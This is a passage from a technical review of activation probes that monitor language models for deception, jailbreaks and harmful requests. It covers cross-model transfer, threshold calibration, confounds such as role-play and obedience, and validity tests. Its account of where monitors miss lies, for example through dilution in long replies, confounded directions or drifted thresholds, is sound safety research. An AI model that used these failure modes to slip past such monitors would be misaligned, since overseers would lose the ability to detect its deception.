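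They also selected each model's layer to maximise the similarity between families, which can only raise the figure of 0.79. The chosen layer is three eighths of the way through Llama and three quarters of the way through Qwen. This selection probably isn't the main reason for the similarity, because they report that similarity is stable over a broad range of middle layers, and using the same relative depth in every model gave almost the same detection results. More importantly, classifiers at a layer one eighth of the way through each model already had an average AUROC of 0.83, so simple features of the text seem to be enough for much of the task.

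The low similarity for Gemma is also hard to interpret. Kim and Han compared only mean differences, and in Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma model the mean difference was nearly useless as a truthfulness probe, while the spread-corrected direction worked well. The low similarity may therefore come from using the mean difference. Kim and Han's detection results support this, since the factuality classifier carried over to Gemma had an AUROC of 0.83 even though the similarity was negative. But Sudakov and colleagues used a more flexible map and also found that pairs involving Gemma aligned worst, so Gemma may really be harder to match.

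Kim and Han also tried steering. They averaged the directions from the other four models, converted the result into a vector for Mistral, and compared the effects of pushing Mistral strongly each way along it. The converted vector raised Mistral's refusal rate by 22 percentage points, while Mistral's own direction raised it by 31 and a random one by 3. For sentiment, the converted vector had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker found roughly similar fractions.

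### Why some transfers say little

An earlier steering study, *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), transferred directions for 11 concepts, including sycophancy, refusal and harmfulness, between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It reported that the transferred direction failed to steer the model as intended in only 4 of 216 cases.

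In those tests, however, they had fitted the map on the same contrastive texts that defined the concept. If a map sends each text's hidden state in one model exactly to that text's hidden state in the other, it also sends the averages for the positive and negative texts to their counterparts, and therefore sends one model's mean difference exactly to the other's. With few enough texts, a map can fit even random numbers exactly, so success in this setting is close to guaranteed.

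Their other experiment is more informative because it used maps fitted on the texts of a different concept. Failures rose to 17 of 216, and many effects were weaker. For instance, Llama 3.1's harmfulness direction raised Llama 2's share of harmful responses from zero to 96% with the map fitted on harmfulness texts, but only to 36% with the map fitted on another concept. Qwen2's direction still raised it to 94% with a map fitted on another concept, so some of the effect doesn't depend on fitting the map to the concept being steered.

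Directions transfer more easily between related models. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) moved steering directions between sizes of Llama 3 and between sizes of GPT-2. They fitted a map from one model to the other using the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens, without any hidden states. Their method relies on both models sharing a token vocabulary, which models from different families usually don't.

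In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each attention head, a unit inside a layer that moves information between tokens. Each probe learned to tell answers that fit the given context from answers that don't. Across heads, probe accuracies correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 between a model and versions of it fine-tuned to handle images. On different datasets, the correlation was still 0.51 to 0.64 between Vicuna and its descendants, but only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral.

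Choi and colleagues conclude that truthful heads are inherited within a model lineage but are not universal. The evidence for inheritance is good, since fine-tuning barely changed the heads' weights. The low figure for Mistral is less informative, because the heads within a layer have no natural order, so there is no particular reason to expect head 7 in Vicuna to match head 7 in Mistral.

A refusal direction added to an unrelated model without a map should fail even if the two models represent refusal identically, as the rotated example showed. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) took a refusal direction from LLaDA 8B, which writes by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right, and applied it to Llama 3 8B, where it had no effect. The paper concludes that the direction is specific to masked diffusion models, but the lack of a map would also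 explain the result.

### A deception probe in a new family

Of these works, only *Rift* trains a deception probe on one model family and applies it to another. It uses 24 facts from geography, science and history, each with an honest answer and an instructed lie, and three small models: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8B) and SmolLM2 1.7B, which has a Llama-style architecture. *Rift* takes hidden states from a layer 65% of the way through each model, computes their cosine similarities to those of 48 neutral anchor prompts, and standardises the similarities within each model. It then trains a logistic regression on the standardised similarities from one model and applies it to those from another.

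All six transfers between model families worked, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98 and an average of 0.933. The lies in this test all came from the same kind of role-play instruction, so the probe could have been detecting the instruction. *Rift* therefore adds a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false, and tests role-play probes on bluffs and bluff probes on role-play. The average AUROC was 0.821 when both the model family and the format of the lie changed.

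Changing only the format, within one family, gave the 0.873 mentioned earlier. A new way of eliciting lies therefore reduced performance more here than a new model family did, although the number of facts is small.

Both formats still ask the model to play a game, and the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers. *Rift* tested the effect of length by adding neutral filler to the honest prompts until they were as long as the lie prompts. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the Qwen probe's AUROC in Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0.

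In nearly every pair, the probe now gave the honest example the more deceptive score. *Rift* notes that the filler changed Phi-3's hidden states far more than the other models', and leaves open whether the original result depended on prompt length or the filler created a new problem. Under either explanation, if meaningless filler can outweigh the difference between a lie and the truth, the probe's score depends on something other than deception.

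Steering experiments give another reason for doubt. *Rift* added the lie direction to Qwen's hidden states during honest answers and got no plausible lie in eight attempts. Strong steering produced incoherent inventions, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest, which *Rift* describes as text in a fiction mode. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying never made it tell the truth. The test covered only one small model, but the results are what one would expect if the direction mainly represented fiction.

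### A shared contrast may not be deception

When a probe transfers through a map fitted on neutral text, the result is hard to explain as an accident of one model's training. Both models must represent some difference between the two sets of examples in matching ways. Sadeghi and Becker's results make this very likely for true and false answers in their three models, and *Rift* gives some evidence of it for instructed lies in Qwen and SmolLM2.

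The shared contrast could still be a confound. Suppose the Llama probe computes the mixture discussed earlier, deception + 0.6 × role-play. If the map matches both features correctly, the probe will compute the same mixture in Qwen. A perfect map would also transfer probes for prompt length, news articles or obedience, so a successful transfer is weaker evidence of what the probe measures when the map is better.

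Testing a transferred probe on the target model doesn't show that it detects deception if the test examples contain the same confound as the training examples. A probe from Llama that detects role-play will score well on Qwen's lies if those lies are also role-play. The same error can appear in two models even without a map between them, as the reversed sandbagging scores in Llama and Gemma showed.

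Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found a clear example of such a confound. They used the same method to build directions separately in each of the four models from *Liars' Bench*, rather than transferring directions between models. Each direction was the difference between the model's average hidden states when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. One of the benchmark's datasets consists largely of models claiming not to know the answers to hazardous questions, although they have shown elsewhere that they do, so the researchers added characters who deny knowing things they know.

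On that dataset, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B, without using any hidden states. In Llama, adding the new characters improved the direction's score, but mainly because the direction now responded to the words of a denial. Al Zami and colleagues then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. At the middle layer, the main character directions did no better than random ones in Llama and Qwen, and the result was borderline in Gemma. One of the character directions did better than chance in Mistral.

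Someone who applied Llama's extended direction to Gemma could easily have found that it flagged denials in both models and taken this as evidence that the models share a representation of deception.

Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction that differences in the replies' wording can't explain. They put the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, such as those about unrecorded details of real places, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. On identically worded replies, this direction separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. The two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time, so even this direction may partly reflect what the questions were about.

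## Can an alarm threshold set on one model be used on another?

Most of the transfer results so far are AUROCs, which don't depend on the alarm threshold. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and, as in the earlier invented example of the Llama and Qwen probes, a threshold set on one model can fail on another even when the probe ranks replies equally well on both.

Suppose probe scores for harmless and deceptive replies are normally distributed in models A and B. In model A, harmless replies average 0 and deceptive replies average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. In model B, the averages are 1 and 7, and both standard deviations are 2. The averages are three standard deviations apart in both models, so the AUROC is 0.983 in both.

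| Threshold | False alarms in A | Recall in A | False alarms in B | Recall in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 (set in A) | 1% | 75% | 25% | 99% |
| 5.65 (set in B) | almost none | 0.4% | 1% | 75% |

An operator who used A's threshold in B would notice the large number of alarms. Using B's threshold in A is a harder mistake to notice, because it produces almost no alarms and the operator might conclude that A is honest.

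The real difference in scale can be much larger. The variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.1 in Llama and 63 to 84 in Gemma. Along a typical direction of length 1, if harmless replies have a mean score of zero, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above that mean would be 0.233 in Llama. The same threshold would flag almost half of all harmless replies in Gemma.

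Standardising the hidden states before training removes this difference in units, but a probability of 0.7 from a logistic regression still needn't mean the same thing in two models. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) used small language models to decide when an assistant should step in. The probability threshold that gave 2% false alarms was 0.680 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.710 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, but 0.355 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.205 for Gemma 3 270M. Using Gemma 3 1B's threshold on the Llama model would give about 10% false alarms. These aren't deception probes, but they show that a threshold may not transfer between models even when their scores are on the same scale.

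### Resetting the threshold on harmless replies

The usual remedy is to calibrate the threshold separately in each model:

1. Collect replies that the new model wrote to the kind of requests the monitor will see, leaving out anything used to train the probe.

2. Score each reply exactly as the monitor will, with the same layer, the same tokens and the same way of combining them.

3. Sort the scores and set the threshold so that 1% of the replies exceed it. With 1,000 replies, it lies between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

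4. Count the alarms on a fresh batch of harmless replies.

In model B, this procedure would give a threshold of about 5.65, but ten alarms are too few to set it precisely. If the true false positive rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 replies will usually contain 4 to 17 alarms, so the chosen threshold could easily have a true rate of 0.5% or 1.7%. With 10,000 replies, the likely range for the true rate narrows to about 0.8 to 1.2%.

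A mistake in the second step affected the best-known result on deception probes. The Apollo probe averages its token scores over a reply, so the threshold should come from the average scores of the harmless replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead pooled the tokens of all the harmless replies and took the 99th percentile of their scores. Correcting this error cut recall from at least 96% to 73.2%. The corrected figure covers only the role-playing dataset, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported a recall of 95 to 99% across their datasets. The correction doesn't affect their AUROCs.

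The drop in recall means that the faulty threshold was too lenient. This is surprising because averages vary less than single tokens, so the top 1% of tokens should start at a higher score than the top 1% of replies, making the faulty threshold too strict. Cooney and colleagues don't explain the drop, but differences in reply length could. Suppose 97 of 100 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 1, while the other three have only 10 tokens each and average 4, 5 and 6. The short replies contribute 30 of the 19,430 tokens, less than 1%, so the faulty threshold is below 1 and all three raise an alarm. A threshold that allows only one alarm per 100 replies has to be between 5 and 6. A deceptive reply averaging 3 would raise an alarm under the faulty threshold but not under the correct one. If this is what happened, the size of the error would depend on the model, because some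 models vary the length of their replies more than others.

Calibration also fails if the harmless replies don't resemble real use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained a linear probe in each of four models and set its threshold on 200 curated instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms. They then measured the false alarms on prompts from real users, and reset the threshold on other real prompts:

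| Model | False alarms on real prompts | Recall before resetting | Recall after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Resetting the threshold cut false alarms to between 3 and 5%, but much of the original recall had depended on the excess alarms. Deception probes could have the same problem, since Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on Alpaca, also a set of curated instructions. A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca may give a much higher rate on real conversations.

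The disadvantage of real traffic is that nobody has checked that the replies are honest. Suppose 1% of the calibration replies in model B are deceptive. They will have some of the highest scores, so the threshold that flags 1% of all replies rises from 5.65 to about 6.35, and recall falls from 75% to 63%. If a model often tells small lies, those lies would raise the threshold in this way, and the monitor would treat them as normal.

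### What harmless replies can't show

In a hypothetical model C, harmless replies have the same mean and spread as in B, but deceptive ones average 3 instead of 7. Calibration gives both models a threshold of 5.65 and a 1% false alarm rate, but recall is 75% in B and 9% in C. Harmless scores have the same distribution in both models, so no amount of harmless data could reveal this difference. Measuring recall requires deceptive replies with trustworthy labels, which are hard to get.

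Tehabsim and colleagues found such differences when they calibrated on real prompts with a target false positive rate of 1%. The four linear probes had similar false positive rates, between 0.4 and 1.2%, but their average recall was 42% in Llama 3, 36% in Llama 2, 29% in Mistral and 19% in Vicuna. An operator who set the same target for all four models would therefore catch more than twice the share of positive cases in Llama 3 as in Vicuna.

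Low recall can come from a badly placed threshold or from a probe that doesn't rank attacks above harmless prompts. On one family of jailbreaks, the probes in Vicuna and Llama 3 both had a recall of zero when calibrated to 5% false alarms. In Vicuna, the AUROC was 0.885, so the attacks scored above most harmless prompts but not above the top 5%. A lower threshold would catch them but would also cause more false alarms. In Llama 3, the AUROC was only 0.586, so no threshold would separate the attacks well from harmless prompts.

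Both problems can occur together. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests, which had reached an AUROC of at least 0.996, on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the old threshold, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing a new threshold using labelled pairs still left an error rate of 23 to 33%, because the AUROC on these pairs was only 0.70 to 0.86.

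*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested safety probes in models that process both images and text, and shows that correcting the false alarm rate can achieve little when a probe's ranking is weak. The target false alarm rate was 5%, but thresholds carried over unchanged gave an average of 35% in Qwen and 34% in SmolVLM2, and 79% in the worst case. Recalibrating on harmless data brought both averages to about 5%, but recall was only 13% in Qwen and 7% in SmolVLM2.

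The same distinction helps to explain the Apollo probe's results on trained lies, where its median AUROC was 0.75 but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of up to 0.68, but the threshold that achieves this would flag about a third of the honest answers. A threshold with exactly 1% false alarms would catch only 8 or 9% of the lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Most of the failure at a usable threshold therefore seems to come from how weakly the probe ranks lies above honest answers, which recalibrating on harmless replies wouldn't fix.

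The follow-up probe had the same AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.65, close to the maximum. That suggests its false positive rate on the organisms' honest answers was well above the 1% target, probably over 10%. (These calculations are rough, because they combine medians over several organisms, and real scores needn't follow a normal curve.)

Labelled examples from the new setting can improve the ranking itself. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic examples to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the AUROC. The equivalent for deception would be 16 verified lies and 16 verified honest replies from the new model.

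### When deception is rare

Even a well-calibrated threshold produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, model B's monitor will raise about 133 false alarms for each true one. With A's threshold of 2.33, it would raise about 2,500 for each true one.

A stricter threshold improves the ratio of true to false alarms but misses more deceptive replies. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, model B would have one false alarm per 10,000 harmless replies, but its recall would fall to 24%, so there would still be about four false alarms for each true one. This threshold is also harder to set, because 100,000 harmless replies would produce only about ten alarms.

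For this reason, developers often use probes as a first filter. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, even though its average AUROC on development data was above 0.95. They consider this too low for a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users. If an alarm only triggers a check by a language model that uses more compute, the threshold can be much lower. Their system passes that model the cases closest to the probe's median score, rather than those near a probability of 0.5, because the probe's probabilities weren't well calibrated.

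An operator with several models could avoid transferring thresholds by reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of replies from each. But this flags an honest model's replies as often as a deceptive one's, so the alarm rate can't show which model deceives more.

### Long prompts in Gemini

A threshold can also fail within a single model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in Gemini. The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of errors on short prompts. A missed attack had a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question had a weight of 2. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50 because attacks are rare.

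They then kept the threshold and tested the probes on long prompts, in which the harmless examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

| How the probe combines tokens | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
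| Highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

All four probes looked acceptable on short prompts, so checking the threshold there would not have revealed the problem with long ones. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short attack: 100 harmful tokens are one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the maximum instead makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Averaging over short stretches and taking the highest result reduces both problems. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

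These probes read the user's prompt. The Apollo probe averages over the model's reply, where a lie can be diluted in the same way. A 20-token lie makes up 10% of a 200-token reply but only 1% of a 2,000-token reply. If Qwen writes longer replies than Llama, a threshold that works in Llama may miss more of Qwen's lies, even if both models represent deception identically. Calibrating the threshold on Qwen's harmless replies would correct the false positive rate but not the dilution.

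The Gemini team adds a second check for cases near the threshold. When the probe sent the least certain 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone.

### After a model update

Reusing a threshold on an updated version of the same model is an easier test than reusing it on a model from another family, because the old and new versions usually share an architecture and much of their training. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes for harmful requests, set the threshold at 1% false alarms, and applied the probes and threshold unchanged to a later version of the same model.

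The false alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when researchers moved a probe from the base version of Mistral 7B to the instruction-tuned version. The AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In a first round of comparisons, mostly from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, false alarms at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In a second round, mostly from one instruction-tuned version to another, they did so in two of nine. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two rounds, so the types of versions compared may not explain the difference in results.

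In one comparison, between two releases of Mistral 7B Instruct, the monitor's recall fell from 74% to 37% and its false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, while its AUROC stayed above 0.97. An operator who tracked only false alarms might have thought the new version was an improvement.

The overall similarity between two versions of a model was a poor guide to whether the threshold still worked. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity score (CKA) of at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the threshold set on Llama 3 gave about three times as many false alarms on Llama 3.1.

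Shire and Kim attribute most of these changes to shifts in the mean and spread of the harmless scores, as in models A and B. Adjusting the old scores for both shifts predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases in the second round, compared with 46 when adjusting for the mean alone.

This suggests an easy check, which is to run the harmless prompts that set the threshold through the new version and count the alarms. In the first round, this check detected 94% of the cases where false alarms had doubled or halved, and cleared 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected 2% of those cases. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target. Recall was then between 35 and 72%. In the Mistral example it was 35%, slightly below the 40% before the update, so the 79% recall at the old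 threshold had depended on allowing more false alarms.

Standardising the new model's hidden states can make the threshold unreliable if the mix of examples changes. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the average of the training data lay between the two groups. When they recomputed the average and spread on traffic that was 99% harmless, the harmless prompts moved towards the centre and closer to the threshold, and false alarms rose to between 5 and 24 times the target. Standardising two model families separately therefore requires the same mix of honest and deceptive replies in both.

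Updating a model can also make a probe's ranking less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of safety probe on altered copies of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. When the weights were stored with less precision, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. A small drop in AUROC could also come with a larger drop in recall at a strict threshold. For the probes that detected high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the median recall at 1% false alarms fell by about 12 percentage points. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models usually still contained the information the probes needed.

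*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on a base model ranked examples about as accurately on its instruction-tuned version and on a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This held in four model families. The paper still advises recalibrating the threshold on each new dataset.

### Tests between model families

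No published experiment seems to have set a deception threshold in one model family and then measured false alarms and recall with it in another. Cooney and colleagues reset the threshold in each of their 31 models, so their results can't show whether one threshold would have worked in all of them. Sadeghi and Becker judged their transferred probes by AUROC, as *Rift* did, and AUROC doesn't measure how well any particular threshold works.

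*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer to answering this question. It trains probes on anchor representations and moves them between models of different sizes and depths, with and without a calibration step. The calibration step suggests that scores may not be directly comparable between models, even when both use the same anchors.

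Fitting a map between two models probably won't preserve a threshold either. Shire and Kim tried this between versions of the same model, which should be the easiest case. They mapped the new version's hidden states into the old version's space and kept the old probe and threshold. An unrestricted linear map preserved the AUROC in all 27 cases, but the false positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every one. With a rotation, the false positive rate was off by that much in 13 cases.

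One likely reason is that a map fitted by least squares pulls its predictions towards the average. If it reproduces only 36% of the variation in model A's harmless scores, the mapped scores have 60% of the original spread (the square root of 0.36). The threshold of 2.33 would then flag about one harmless reply in 19,000 instead of one in 100, and recall would probably fall too. Sadeghi and Becker's maps between families often reproduced an even smaller share of the variation in the hidden states.

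A threshold set on one model can sometimes work on another. *HalluProbe* (2026) detects backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training, in models that process images and text. Its accuracy changed only slightly when the threshold came from a different underlying model. The paper suggests that the exact threshold matters little because the method pushes the scores of clean and backdoored models so far apart. A borrowed threshold could also work for a deception probe if its scores had an equally wide gap in every model and the gaps fell in the same range, but the Apollo probe has no such gap on trained lies.

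## Which tests would show that two probes track the same concept?

Good AUROCs, a successful transfer and a working threshold are all possible when two probes track role-play instead of deception. A claim that they track the same concept therefore needs tests that it could fail. Here are six, roughly in order of difficulty:

| Test | Result that would count against sameness | Published for deception across families? |
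|---|---|---|
| Shared items, with labels checked in each model | One probe does well and the other is at chance or below | Yes, in Llama and Gemma |
| Item-by-item agreement within each label | The two probes' scores are unrelated, though each probe is consistent with itself | Apparently not |
| Table of concepts and models | A deception score agrees better with the other model's role-play score than with its deception score | Apparently not |
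| Controls that break confounds | One probe follows a confound that the other ignores | Partly (obedience, length, wording) |
| Items that behave differently in one model | Many kinds of lie score high in one model and low in the other | Not systematically |
| Pushing along the direction and removing it | Removing it reduces lying in one model and something else in the other | Apparently not |

### Shared items, labelled separately in each model

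Both probes need to score the same items, or a difference in scores may come from the items. An item can be a fixed text that both models read, or a question that each model answers in its own words. Fixed texts give a cleaner comparison, but at least one of the models did not write them, so it is worth running both versions.

von Klinski and colleagues used shared questions. They sampled five answers per question from each model as a helpful assistant, to check what it normally says. They kept a question only if Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B all gave the true answer as assistants and the false one in character. That left 1,486 questions, each with two replies from three models.

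Sadeghi and Becker recorded which trivia questions their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models could answer. The labels agreed between models with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so copying them from one model to another would have been a mistake. Suppose two models each fail on 80% of questions and their labels have a kappa of 0.6. The labels would agree on 87% of questions, compared with 68% by chance, and copying them would give the second model the wrong label on about one question in eight.

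If one probe ranks such items well and the other is at chance, they probably don't track the same concept, at least not on these items. A moderate gap in AUROC is weaker evidence, because noise alone can produce one.

### Agreement within each label

The next step is to compare the two probes' scores item by item. Over the whole set, the scores will correlate even if the probes share nothing except the ability to predict the label. Suppose that half of the items are deceptive, that deceptive items score d standard deviations above honest ones in both models, and that the remaining variation is independent noise. Then

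correlation = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + 1)

The correlation is 0.50 when d = 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, and 0.69 when d = 3. It is zero among the deceptive items alone and among the honest items alone. The experimenter should therefore compute the correlation separately within each label to see whether both probes rank the same lies as more deceptive than others.

Two probes that track the same concept can still have a low correlation within a label, because their scores may be mostly noise once the label is fixed. To measure that noise, the experimenter can reword every item and correlate each probe's new scores with its old ones. If this correlation is 0.8 for the Llama probe and 0.5 for the Qwen probe, the highest correlation to expect between the two probes is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. A result of 0.55 would be close to that maximum, while 0.05 would be strong evidence against their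 tracking the same concept.

It is hard to predict how closely deception probes will agree. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) prompted seven language models to rate the same texts on several concepts. The average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. These ratings aren't probe scores, but they suggest that good agreement on sentiment wouldn't tell us much about agreement on a more contested concept.

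Two probes can also agree across examples with the same label because both respond to something else that varies among those examples, such as reply length. The remaining tests check for this.

### A table of concepts and models

Campbell and Fiske's comparisons cross several traits with several methods. Here the concepts are the traits and the models take the place of the methods. An experimenter would train probes for deception, role-play and sentiment in both Llama and Qwen, then score a balanced set of items, with every combination of the three in equal numbers. These correlations are invented:

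| | Qwen deception | Qwen role-play | Qwen sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama deception** | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **Llama role-play** | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| **Llama sentiment** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The deception probes fail because Llama's deception score correlates more strongly with Qwen's role-play score (0.70) than with Qwen's deception score (0.60). Without the role-play comparison, 0.60 would look like decent agreement. The probes fail even though the comparison uses the whole set, where the shared deception label raises the correlation between the two deception scores. The sentiment probes pass, so the procedure can detect a match when there is one.

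In the table, Llama's deception score tracks role-play more closely than Qwen's does (0.70 against 0.50), so the Llama probe is probably the worse of the two. But the Qwen probe is flawed too, because both figures should be near zero in a balanced set.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies Campbell and Fiske's table to ergonomic assessments, lists the further requirement that two measures of one trait correlate more strongly than measures of different traits taken by the same method. If Llama's deception and role-play scores correlate at 0.70, the 0.60 fails this requirement too. Llama's scores could correlate this highly if, for instance, all of its probes responded to length.

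How large the gap must be is a matter of judgement. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that no principled threshold exists for how high a correlation with the wrong construct may be. An experimenter needs at least enough items to distinguish the two figures. The gap between 0.60 and 0.70 is only about one and a half standard errors with 100 items, but more than four with 1,000.

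The table is most informative when the two deception probes come from different kinds of examples.

Parts of such a table exist. Natarajan and colleagues compared deception probes with control probes, but only within a single model. *Don't Ask* (2026) studies concepts other than deception in several models, and compares probes with the models' numerical ratings of themselves. For four of the six pairs of concepts, the correlation between the probes didn't explain the correlation between the ratings. So two methods can give different results about how concepts are related, even in the same model.

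### Controls that break confounds

The balanced set deals with role-play and sentiment, but other confounds need their own controls:

- **Fiction and honest role-play.** The model writes a story about a liar, or plays a character who tells the truth. Both should score like ordinary honest replies.
- **Sincere error.** The model repeats a mistake that it also makes under a neutral prompt. A lie probe should not flag it.
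- **Paraphrase.** Rewording a lie should barely change its score.
- **Matched length and format.** The gap between lies and honest replies should survive when both have the same length and layout. "Yes" should be the honest answer as often as "no".
- **Shuffled labels.** The experimenter retrains both probes with the same random labels. Any agreement between these two probes on new items comes from the shared examples, and the real probes have to agree more than that.

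*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions. An experimenter who only retrained the probe for each control would test a different probe each time.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran several controls on two deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained in Llama 3.3 70B. Both probes flagged 87 to 100% of the replies in which Llama was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line. They flagged fewer than 36% of the replies in which Llama paraphrased or translated somebody else's deceptive line. The probes disagreed almost completely when Llama played a medieval peasant and said false things that a peasant would believe. The role-play probe flagged 96% of these replies, and the probe trained on contrasting instructions flagged 4%.

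Whether all of these alarms are false depends on how one defines dishonesty. Gupta and colleagues count sarcasm as honest because the model is clearly not trying to fool anyone. Cooney and colleagues leave intention out of their definition of a lie, so sarcasm comes close to counting as a lie.

Controls are even more useful when the same recipe goes through them in several models. This is how five of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested did when the true answer disobeyed a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it:

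| Examples used to train the probe | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.170 | 0.074 | 0.285 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.393 | 0.113 | 0.795 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |

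The probes in the first row follow obedience in all three models. They may well track the same concept, but it isn't deception.

The last row is direct evidence that this probe does not measure the same thing in both models. When both replies followed the same character prompt, it scored 0.901 in Llama and 0.934 in Gemma 3, so the two versions looked interchangeable. But on the obedience test, one is almost always wrong and the other almost always right. The researchers chose the layer separately for each model, which may account for some of the difference, but the two probes as built are different measures.

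Other confounds produce equally large differences between models. In one test, a character privately holds a false belief that it does not have to express. The probe trained on true and false statements in a chat scored 0.791 on this test in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4.

Researchers can edit existing replies so that only the confound changes, instead of collecting new ones. Klein also made placebo edits, replacing neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much any edit moves a score. These edits typically moved it by 1 to 6% of the gap between the two classes.

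Changing only the target concept does not show whether a probe also follows a confound. In the restaurant reviews, changing the opinion of the service moved the most accurate probes by 84 to 119% of the gap, roughly as it should, but changing the opinion of the food moved the same probes by anywhere from −10 to 89%.

### Items that behave differently in one model

Two probes can pass a test on average and still disagree about particular kinds of lie. Psychologists look for such cases by checking whether people from different groups who have the same level of a trait answer a question differently. For probes, the experimenter would compare their results on items where both models hold the same belief and give the same kind of reply.

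Suppose the scores in each model run from 0 for the average honest reply to 1 for the average lie, and that white lies average 0.9 in Llama and 0.2 in Qwen, while all other kinds of lie are close to 1 in both. If the gap persists when the experimenter rewords the items, the claim that the probes track the same concept has to exclude white lies. If half of the kinds show such gaps, the results give that claim little support.

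The closest published results are for the probe that von Klinski and colleagues built to ignore obedience. These are its AUROCs with both replies after the same character prompt:

| Character | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
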